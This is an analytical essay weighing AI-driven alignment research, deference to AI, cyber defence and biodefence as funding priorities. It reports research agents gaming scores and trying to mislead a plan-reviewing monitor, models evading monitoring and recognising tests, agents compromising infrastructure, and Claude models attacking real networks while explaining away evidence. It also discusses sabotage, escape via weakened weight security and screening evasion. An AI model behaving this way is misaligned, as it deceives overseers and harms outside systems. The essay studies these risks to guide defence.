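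Carlsmith replies that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capabilities research and other valuable work, so companies have a strong reason to solve them. He admits that the solutions might come too late, and that errors in other fields may matter less than errors in alignment. His more promising reply is to automate the easily checked research first and use it to improve the checking. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments on methods that split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge, or on whether good behaviour in easy cases carries over to hard ones.

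This order of work seems right, but it is far from certain to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues note that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods can't properly combine answers whose errors are related. Training an AI on easy tasks and hoping its skill carries over to hard ones has a similar problem, because people need some way to tell whether it did. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on finished research that the AI has never seen, or on problems that experts can judge but ordinary supervisors can't. Such tests would show whether a method helps people reach the right answer, which is what a funder would most want to know.

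The sabotage objection is that an AI secretly pursuing its own aims might plant errors in safety research or pretend to be less capable than it is. Carlsmith replies that an alignment MVP needs to be only about as good as top human researchers, so people don't need to detect sabotage by a superintelligence. He adds that even simpler automated research could help develop ways to detect or prevent hidden aims before anyone relies on more capable systems.

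In the August trial, Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a better score. In some others, it built training data that imitated a test, or it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. No cheating attempt became a winning method. The agents were trying to score well, and nothing in the results suggests that they were trying to make a later model unsafe.

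The low figure is only mildly reassuring. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor also ran on the same model as the agents, so they may share blind spots. According to OpenAI's documents, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. If this continues, a low rate of detected cheating will become weaker evidence of good behaviour.

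Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do expert-level alignment research. One reason is that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He concludes that for at least some time before a loss of control, somebody would probably have an AI that could serve as an alignment MVP. If he is right, the helpful skill arrives no later than the dangerous one. But his argument doesn't show that the time between them, which he calls the sweet spot, would be long enough to use.

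In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that research agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system, paused an important form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and resumed the work under tighter restrictions. The incident was much less serious than a loss of control over the company, but it shows that an AI can do harm with the access that research requires before it can match top human researchers.

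### When to hand over the decisions

Developers may eventually find that people are too slow to supervise the research, or that AI systems are too capable to contain. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what they should do then. It uses "deferring" to mean letting AI do almost all the work of building safer successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. People would keep control over long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

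The essay recommends deferring to AI that is only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, the implementation of that research, and strategy. One reason is that a less capable AI is less likely to have hidden aims, easier to oversee, and less able to take power if something went wrong. Extra capability may also be unnecessary, because an AI only as clever as top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. At that speed, it could do two and a half years of thinking in a month.

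Redwood hopes that if the first AI that humans defer to is trustworthy and wise enough, it will make its successor more so, and that successor will do the same. Bowkis and colleagues worry that each generation of AI will instead pass on errors that nobody has noticed. The difference is large over ten generations. If each generation independently has a 5% chance of introducing a disastrous error, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If the chance starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the total is just under 10%.

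The time this takes is also uncertain. If reaching the next level of capability takes two months and keeping it safe adds 50% more work, the developer needs about a one-month lead over its rivals. Redwood thinks the extra work could be negligible or many times larger than the capabilities work. If the first deference goes well, the essay estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% of managing the remaining risks with a lead of around a month. This is a personal estimate, and getting the first deference right is a large part of the problem.

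The advice to stay near the minimum capability needed is sensible but hard to follow, since nobody knows what that minimum is. An AI at the minimum may also be very capable in unexpected ways. Redwood is unsure whether the AI must be able to learn new things as well as top human experts do. If it must, it would probably be far better than people at most tasks, because it could learn from much more data. Judgement could also lag behind other skills, so by the time an AI is wise enough to make safety decisions, it might be dangerously good at hacking.

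Redwood would much prefer gaining more time to deferring to AI, and it accepts that handing over decisions in a rush would be hugely risky. It also suggests handing over only some tasks at first and leaving others, such as strategic decisions, to people. That would let developers learn from a limited handover before they rely on a complete one.

### Danger and payoff at each level

The table uses the same 0 to 4 danger scale as before. The numbers are rough judgements based on the evidence above. Harm from speeding up capabilities research counts against payoff, so the danger columns exclude it.

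| Level | Added misuse | Harmful action by the AI | Strategic payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | 0 | 1 | Low for an extra project, since companies will pay for most of it |
| Unaided empirical projects | 0 | 2–3 | Moderate, and possibly high for neglected failures that people can measure |
| Top-expert research | 1 | 3 | Very high if people can check the conceptual work; possibly negative if they can't |
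| Safety decisions | 1 | 4 | Very high or disastrous, depending on the AI and the alternative |

Assisting researchers and running projects unaided both add little risk of misuse because models already on sale can do both. Unaided projects score higher for harmful action by the AI because the agents train other models. A score of 2 is fair if the agents work on small models in an isolated system and people review the results, but 3 is more appropriate once their methods go into a widely used model.

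Research at the level of top experts would probably need a model past the highest published thresholds for AI research, which gives a total misuse score of 4. Public models such as GPT-6.2 Astra have passed one threshold but not the highest, so the table subtracts 3. The remaining step is only 1 point but could be the most dangerous on the scale, since anyone who stole the model would gain a tireless team of expert AI researchers. The score for harmful action is 3 while people supervise the work and approve each new model, and 4 once they stop.

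Funders would now do best to support both unaided projects on measurable failures and research on how to check conceptual work. Better checking would make the smaller projects more useful and narrow the very wide range of possible outcomes from expert-level research.

How much leaving safety decisions to AI reduces risk, if at all, depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose a rushed handover has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. If keeping people in charge carries a 30% chance because a reckless rival is about to overtake them, the handover halves the risk. But if an agreement with that rival would bring the risk down to 5%, the handover is three times as risky as the agreement.

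## Cyber defence

Some software mistakes let an outsider read secrets, take control of a machine or shut it down. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, a way of using it is an exploit, and a repair is a patch. Besides protecting AI models, better cyber defence could stop attackers from disabling hospitals and power grids.

AI could help with at least four tasks: finding and fixing flaws in existing software, rewriting old programs in safer languages, proving that code does what it should, and guarding the weights of AI models. Finding flaws takes almost the same skill as attacking software, while rewriting programs and proving code correct take less of that skill.

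### Finding and fixing flaws

An AI looking for a flaw to repair does most of what an attacker's AI would do. It reads the code, guesses where the programmer's assumptions might fail, and builds an input to test them. If the program crashes or leaks data, the flaw is real, and the input that revealed it is also the start of an exploit. The two jobs differ only after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker tries to use the flaw to take control of the machine. Even the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

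DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see whether AI could find and patch software flaws without people. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams' systems found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and patched 11 of those. Searching 54 million lines of code cost about $359,000. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems are available as open source, so attackers can use them too.

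Anthropic then tried this on a much larger scale in Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to companies that maintain important software. Anthropic (2026) said at the launch that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few months earlier, a weaker Claude model had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks.

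Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself, and repairs there have been much slower. The table combines the May update, the dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) recorded at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
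| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

### Why repairs fall behind

Most of the findings seem to be real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94%. But people must do this review, and Anthropic calls it the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. The reports then go to maintainers, many of them volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

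Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. The situation is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and had only just received some of the reports. Another 3,225 reports were sent without an independent check, so some of the backlog may not be real flaws.

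There are also reasons to discount the counts. In September, the security analyst Patrick Garrity compared Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A funder who multiplied Claude's count of serious flaws by some value per flaw would therefore overestimate the benefit.

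Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Mozilla could fix its own browser, and business customers using a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But a patch protects only those who install it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes a consultant saying that older industrial systems can be hard to patch or unable to run modern protections. Better AI may write the patch, but a water company may still be reluctant to shut down a pump to install it.

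Partial repair can also achieve little. Suppose a program has ten exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. The attacker has a 97% chance of finding at least one. Fixing five flaws lowers that chance only to 83%, while fixing nine lowers it to 30%. So it may be better to fix a few critical programs thoroughly than to remove some of the flaws from thousands.

### What attackers use now

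Many current attacks don't need an undiscovered flaw. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise since September in attacks with autonomous hacking tools. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's finding that attackers were locating weak passwords and exposed services much faster than before, and were not using new vulnerabilities or even known, unpatched ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that some of the tools began as legitimate products for testing one's own network, and that attackers often run them on open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

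Whether AI currently helps attackers more than defenders therefore depends heavily on how careful the defender is. AI has made careless organisations much easier to attack, but the NCSC still thinks basic measures such as strong authentication and closing unneeded connections will help against these tools. For ordinary crime, those measures may reduce risk more than finding another thousand flaws would.

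Defenders such as hospitals also have to worry about an AI agent breaking something, while attackers mostly don't, and better models won't remove that disadvantage. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon warns that this may make it hard for automated defence to keep up. He suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system directly.

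Software flaws still matter and may soon matter more. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a Verizon report in which attackers started 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. This roughly indicates the share of attack paths that patching could address. A funder shouldn't use it directly in the payoff formula, though, because an attacker trying to steal a model from a well-run AI company is more likely to need an unknown flaw than a criminal looking for any company with a weak password.

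A test in December suggests that good basic security may not be enough for long. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that experts spent five months designing and building it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 completed attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

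The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The NCSC does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any well-defended organisation, but it suspects the simulated network was more secure than many real ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Very few of the maintainers in Project Glasswing could do that.

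### What the skill can do by accident

A model with strong hacking skills can cause harm even when nobody intends an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to it.

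In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the exercise even when this could cause harm. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers replayed parts of this incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

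Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no aim beyond completing the exercise. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models wanted to escape or gain power, but much better evidence that a skilled model can do serious damage while trying to finish its assigned task. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a system connected to other people's computers.

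Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, but a separate monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the worst incident because it relied on that reasoning and classified the systems as simulated.

Finding flaws in code doesn't usually require an internet connection. A defender can put a copy of the program on an isolated machine, let the model attack it, and carry the results out by hand. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Testing a live network is more dangerous because the model has to be connected to systems people rely on.

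### Giving defenders a head start

If attackers and defenders need the same skill, it helps to give defenders access first, which is called differential access. Project Glasswing is a large example. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the first 50 if they met the security requirements.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the November 2026 release of one underlying model in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The defenders' advantage is fuller access to the same model, so it could last as long as the safeguards hold and no rival offers a similarly capable model without them.

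The NCSC estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to six months behind the best models and could reach skill comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. Once the weights are public, nobody can check a user's identity or withdraw access, and users may be able to remove any safeguards.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can repair flaws. In just over five months between May and November, the number of patched flaws in Anthropic's open-source programme rose by 532, while the number reported rose by 3,491. A head start of four to six months could therefore end with most of the reported flaws still open. It would be much more useful to a company like Mozilla, which can fix its own code quickly, than to a volunteer who maintains a widely used library at weekends.

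Giving more partners access also raises the chance that an attacker gets in through one of them. If each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 22% with 50 partners and about 63% with 200. A leaked account is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it, but someone has to notice the leak first. Adding a partner makes sense if it can patch important software, and much less sense if it will only produce more reports for others to handle.

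### Rewriting old code

Many older programs are written in C or C++, which require the programmer to track which memory the program may use and when. A mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data they should not be able to access. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, either by rejecting the code at compile time or by stopping the program when the error occurs.

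About two thirds of the roughly 95 flaws with public catalogue entries on Anthropic's November dashboard were memory errors. The sample includes many programs in C and C++, so the share would be lower for software in general. Several of the critical flaws were of other kinds, including one that let strangers bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat, which rewriting the program in Rust would not have prevented.

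An AI that translates a program has to preserve the program's behaviour, but it doesn't have to identify which mistakes an attacker could exploit. The translation can remove flaws without anyone having to discover, confirm and report them. The new version still has to reach users, and a water company that puts off small patches may be even slower to replace the whole program.

The best-documented example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, whose creator used Claude to translate it from the language Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers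 about a year.

Bun's old Zig code could write one place past the end of a list, and a change during translation to Rust made this error easier to reach. Rust's built-in check stopped the program before it could write to memory outside the list. A crash is usually much better than giving an attacker a way to corrupt data. Zig can make the same check, but Bun's developers had switched it off on Mac and Linux to make the program faster.

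The port is good evidence that AI can translate a large program quickly. As evidence about security it is weaker, for several reasons:

- Sumner counts 128 fixed bugs, including crashes and memory leaks, but doesn't compare the number of exploitable flaws before and after.
- About 4% of the new Rust code sits in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer can bypass some of the language's checks, and Bun still depends on large components in C and C++.
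- The port introduced 19 known new bugs, all since fixed. Bun also had a test suite with about a million individual checks that worked in either language, which many old programs don't have.
- Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. That model also had strong hacking skills, so the project doesn't show that a less dangerous one could have done the work.

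It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from Rust. Sumner doesn't blame Zig for the old bugs and says that other projects using it avoided them. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, describes Sumner's early way of working as fast and ambitious but with mediocre engineering results. If he is right, a careful clean-up in Zig might have achieved part of the gain.

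An AI that rewrites software could also sabotage it. The change to Bun added about a million lines, far more than anyone could read closely. Memory safety would not stop an AI from inserting a secret password that opens the program to outsiders, and tests written for normal use might never try it. Having other copies of the same model review the code is useful, but they could share its blind spots or aims.

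### Proving code correct

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of error than a memory-safe language can. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do, and then someone constructs a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step. With a good specification, the proof could rule out memory errors and also mistakes in logic, such as a critical Glasswing flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge a bank's website.

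The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it requires. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that roughly 9,000 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, matched their specification. This took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools. At the same rate, a program the size of Bun would take more than a thousand person-years, which is why IFP recommended waiting for better AI. Now that AI writes such proofs well, preparing specifications looks more urgent.

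Developers can benefit from formal proofs without proving a whole program correct. Amazon's engineers wrote a simplified model of Cedar, a system that decides who may access what, and proved properties of the model in the proof language Lean. They then ran the real program and the model on huge numbers of inputs to look for differences. The proofs exposed four bugs and the testing another 21. This approach takes much less work than proving the full program correct but gives a weaker guarantee, because the real code could still differ from the model on an untested input.

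Proof-writing is less dangerous than flaw-finding because the AI needs skill in logic more than in intrusion. The two skills still overlap, since a proof that fails at a particular line may point to a flaw there. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a sound checker will reject the result if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. But they must check the specification themselves, because an AI with hidden aims could write one that leaves out the property that matters.

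A sound proof that a login page checks passwords correctly does not protect an employee whose password is "password1", and the NCSC sees attackers exploiting this kind of weakness today.

### Securing model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring. Weight security therefore affects the danger of every other task that needs a powerful model, including automated alignment research. Differential access, which gives trusted defenders a head start, also depends on weight security, because defenders lose that head start if a thief has the same model.

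The network simulated in December belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models' goal was to take over its research section. The company is a fair, though simplified, stand-in for an AI company. This suggests that developers will have to protect their models' weights against attackers about as skilled as the models themselves.

Much of the protection for model weights doesn't require very capable AI. Weights are very large files, so limiting outgoing data can greatly slow a thief. If the weights take up one terabyte and the company's systems can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them takes more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Requiring two people to approve access and keeping the weights on fewer machines also help. AI can sort alerts, look for mistakes in settings and find people who have access they no longer need.

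The danger rises sharply if an AI can change these protections itself, because it could then weaken them to escape or to let a thief in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and its later assessment describe how the company tightened its monitoring and the security of its test systems after the 2026 incidents. Those changes matter even for a model that nobody suspects of hidden aims, since recklessness alone can cause a breach.

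The benefit of guarding a model's weights also fades, because once an open model is equally capable, stealing the guarded one gives an attacker little they couldn't already get. Weight security is therefore most valuable for the newest models, especially unreleased ones.

### Scoring the four tasks

These scores use the 0 to 4 danger scale from earlier. They apply to defenders using models on general sale, unless the table mentions a restricted one.

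| Task | Added misuse | Harmful action by the AI | Strategic payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | 0, or 1 with a restricted model | 2 on an isolated copy, 3 on a live network | Moderate, but high where owners can patch quickly |
| Rewriting old code | 0 | 2 | Moderate, and higher for critical programs exposed to the internet |
| Proving code correct | 0 | 1 | High for small critical components, low for whole organisations |
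| Securing model weights | 0 | 1 for advice, 3 with control of the protections | High while the model is well ahead of open ones |

The zeros are for added danger, and the total danger is large. Flaw-finding would score 4 for total misuse, but a defender who uses GPT-6.2 Astra adds little danger, because the model is already on sale and has passed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking. Proof-writing and rewriting should have lower totals, because a model could in principle be good at either without being an expert attacker. Developers would have to train such a model deliberately, since general coding models tend to acquire attacking skills too.

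Another AI search for flaws is probably a poor use of a charity's money at the moment. Paying maintainers to review and repair the flaws already reported would do more, as would funding specifications and test suites that make later proofs and rewrites possible. For an AI company, the first choice is protecting its own weights, because only the company can do that.

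## Biological defence

Some of the most useful defensive tasks in biology, unlike finding software flaws, require little of the attacker's knowledge. For example, software can detect an unfamiliar virus in airport sewage without information on how to make one. But attackers have large advantages in biology, so a safe task may still reduce catastrophic risk too little.

"Biological defence" covers at least five tasks, which need very different systems:

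- Companies that make DNA to order can use AI to screen the orders for dangerous sequences.
- Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs and use AI to spot a new outbreak.
- Investigators can use AI to trace an engineered pathogen to the place that made it, which specialists call attribution.
- Drug companies can use AI to design vaccines and treatments.
- Manufacturers and building managers can use AI to improve respirators and indoor air.

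### How much risk there is to remove

The most direct estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might change the danger. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The generalists' answers were similar to those of the median expert:

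| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies keep their models' weights private and block attempts to trick the models into giving dangerous help. Major economies also legally require DNA companies to check both orders and customers. In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of yearly risk, and the measures remove 0.85 of them.

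That is a very large effect for two fairly ordinary policies, but the experts judged them together. A project that only improved screening software would deserve credit for at most part of the 0.85 points, so the full figure overstates the case for ranking screening among the best tasks in biology. Keeping weights private across the whole industry is also hard, since open models are often only months behind the best private ones.

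Most participants forecast that AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The yearly risk may still be below 1.5%, because a model can pass a written test and be little help to someone with no laboratory experience, and the panel may have given the test too much weight. A range of 0.3% to 1.5% seems reasonable.

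*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures by a different method, a simple model based on past cases and expert judgement. The model covers only lone attackers. If AI gave another 10% of science and engineering graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, this increase amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

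Neither study estimates the chance of human extinction. That chance would be far smaller, because the world could recover from nearly all the epidemics these forecasts cover.

### Why attackers start ahead

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined who has the advantage in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, summarises the five asymmetries they found. Four favour attackers:

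- Speed: a pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.
- Cost: making one vial of something dangerous is far cheaper than making billions of vaccine doses.
- Range of threats: an attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or engineer a new one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Tolerance for failure: attackers can keep trying until someone stops them, but defenders can't afford to let a single pandemic through.

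The fifth asymmetry favours defenders, who have more money and better laboratories and can mostly work in the open. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), another summary of the study, warns that this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

Defending against a biological attack can cost far more than mounting one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who then ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over a billion dollars on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later synthesised a related virus for about $100,000, so defence cost roughly 10,000 times as much as attack.

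The fourth asymmetry is the least secure of the five, because it depends on the assumption that every successful release causes a pandemic. If doctors notice an outbreak early and people have good masks, a released pathogen can infect few people. The attacker's advantage therefore depends partly on which defences are already in place.

### When a tool helps both sides equally

Protein design shows why these asymmetries matter for a ranking. AI can now design proteins that don't exist in nature. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes how such proteins can capture a pathogen so a test can detect it, or attach to a virus and block it. The same tools could help someone design a new toxin. Moulange considers them about equally useful to attackers and defenders, but argues that equal help is not enough when attackers are already ahead.

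Suppose design takes each side ten months. The attacker then needs two more months, while the defender needs 14 more for trials, manufacturing and distribution. A tool that halves the design time cuts the attacker's total from 12 months to 7 and the defender's from 24 to 19. Both save five months, which is 42% of the attacker's time but only 21% of the defender's.

Moulange's argument is a good reason to be wary of claims that a design tool will "transform pandemic preparedness", but it doesn't prove that the tool does more harm than good. Getting a vaccine five months earlier during a pandemic could save millions of lives, while an attacker with no deadline might gain little from saving the same time. The tool also helps only attackers whose main obstacle is design, which is more likely to be true of a state weapons programme than of a terrorist group.

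Drug design might favour defenders in the long run. In the 2025 essay *The four pillars*, Snyder-Beattie hypothesises that every organism that copies itself must contain complicated machinery that some simpler molecule can block, as many antibiotics do. An attacker could misuse such molecules too, but they would not spread by themselves. If he is right, a country that could quickly mass-produce any molecule could counter any pathogen, though this defence would depend on factories as much as on AI.

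### What a detector can teach an attacker

Moulange thinks that detection and attribution, unlike protein design, offer attackers no advantage. One objection is that an attacker could use a detector to find out what it misses. Researchers have tried this with DNA screening, which makes it the best test of the objection.

Screening software usually compares an order with a database of known dangerous sequences and flags the order for review if the closest match is dangerous. This comparison works well for familiar threats. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test by the American standards agency in which every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, companies can also check who the customer is, an independent safeguard that does not replace checking the sequence.

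AI-designed sequences are harder for screening tools to recognise. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern so that they looked different but might still work. The tools could not reliably detect the new versions. The team then worked with the tools' developers on patches that greatly improved detection.

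In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave the four patched tools a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and escapes the patched software. But they expect better design tools to make this kind of screening less effective, and eventually useless if AI can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

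These studies partly contradict Moulange. Access to the screening software allowed the researchers to learn which designs it missed, and a hostile group with the same access could try to do the same. The studies also show that defenders can use this knowledge first, since the researchers repaired the weakness before publishing and made the most sensitive data available only on request. So a screening tool is much less dangerous if its developers limit who can test sequences on it and watch for customers who seem to be probing it.

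Snyder-Beattie expects detection to favour defenders in the long run, because checking whether something is dangerous should be easier for AI than designing it. That may prove true, but it isn't yet true of DNA screening, because software that predicts what a sequence does, instead of what it resembles, is not ready for use. Wittmann and Wheeler's team don't know whether such software could work when a company sees only a small part of a design, and they think screeners will probably also need information about the customer and about other orders. *ADAPT*, published in 2026, proposes a research programme on the problem. An earlier American programme, run by Matheny's former agency, IARPA, produced three screening tools and took the first steps towards predicting function.

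The effectiveness of screening also depends on how many companies do it. If nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, a careful attacker will look for one that doesn't, and better screening software at the others will make little difference. This is why the forecasters' scenario included a legal requirement.

### Tracing a pathogen to its source

Attribution software estimates whether someone engineered a pathogen and, if so, which region or even laboratory it came from. Moulange values it as a deterrent, because attackers may hold back if they expect investigators to identify them. Deterrence requires evidence good enough to convince a court.

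Deterrence works only on people who fear being caught. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that suicidal terrorists are hard to punish. If attackers who fear punishment account for half of the risk and better attribution deters a fifth of them, the total risk falls by only a tenth. That reduction would still be useful, and it would come mostly from deterring states, which have the best laboratories.

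The software needs knowledge of how laboratories work but doesn't have to design anything. An attacker with a copy might use it to check whether a pathogen would be traced to someone else, so developers have some reason to restrict access too. A mistake could also lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country, so human investigators should confirm any result.

### Finding an outbreak early

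Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect pathogens that ordinary tests, which each look for a particular pathogen, would miss. This matters most for a disease that spreads widely before anyone feels ill. HIV, for example, spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, partly because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear.

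*The four pillars* sets a target of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so a detection system has to recognise the pathogen by the time about one person in a thousand has been infected. *The four pillars* estimates that a first version would cost less than about $100 million a year.

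*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this might require in the United States. In its example, laboratories read 145 billion short pieces of genetic material every day from aircraft waste at ten international airports, plus 16 million longer pieces from the noses of 10,000 volunteers. No team of people could look through that much data, so software has an obvious role. The software must be good at statistics and recognising sequences, but it doesn't need knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

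The software's reliability matters more than its sophistication. If it checked ten airports every day with a 1% false alarm rate, officials would receive about 37 false alarms a year and might start to ignore them. Slow decisions are just as harmful. If infections double every three days and officials take two weeks to confirm an alert, the outbreak grows about 25-fold in that time. Funding a confirmation laboratory that works at weekends might therefore reduce risk more than improving the model would.

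Attackers learn less from this kind of detector than from screening software. They could study published sampling sites, but they would find it hard to test whether the detector misses a pathogen without releasing that pathogen.

### Whether defence can ever be enough

Barnett and Scher, who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that defensive acceleration can make the world safe. They imagine a future in which governments regulate AI lightly and very capable systems spread to many people, including terrorists, so defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. They expect attack to be much easier than defence with some technologies, and their main example is biological weapons. They consider it reckless to rely on defence alone and would prefer to build the means to halt dangerous AI development.

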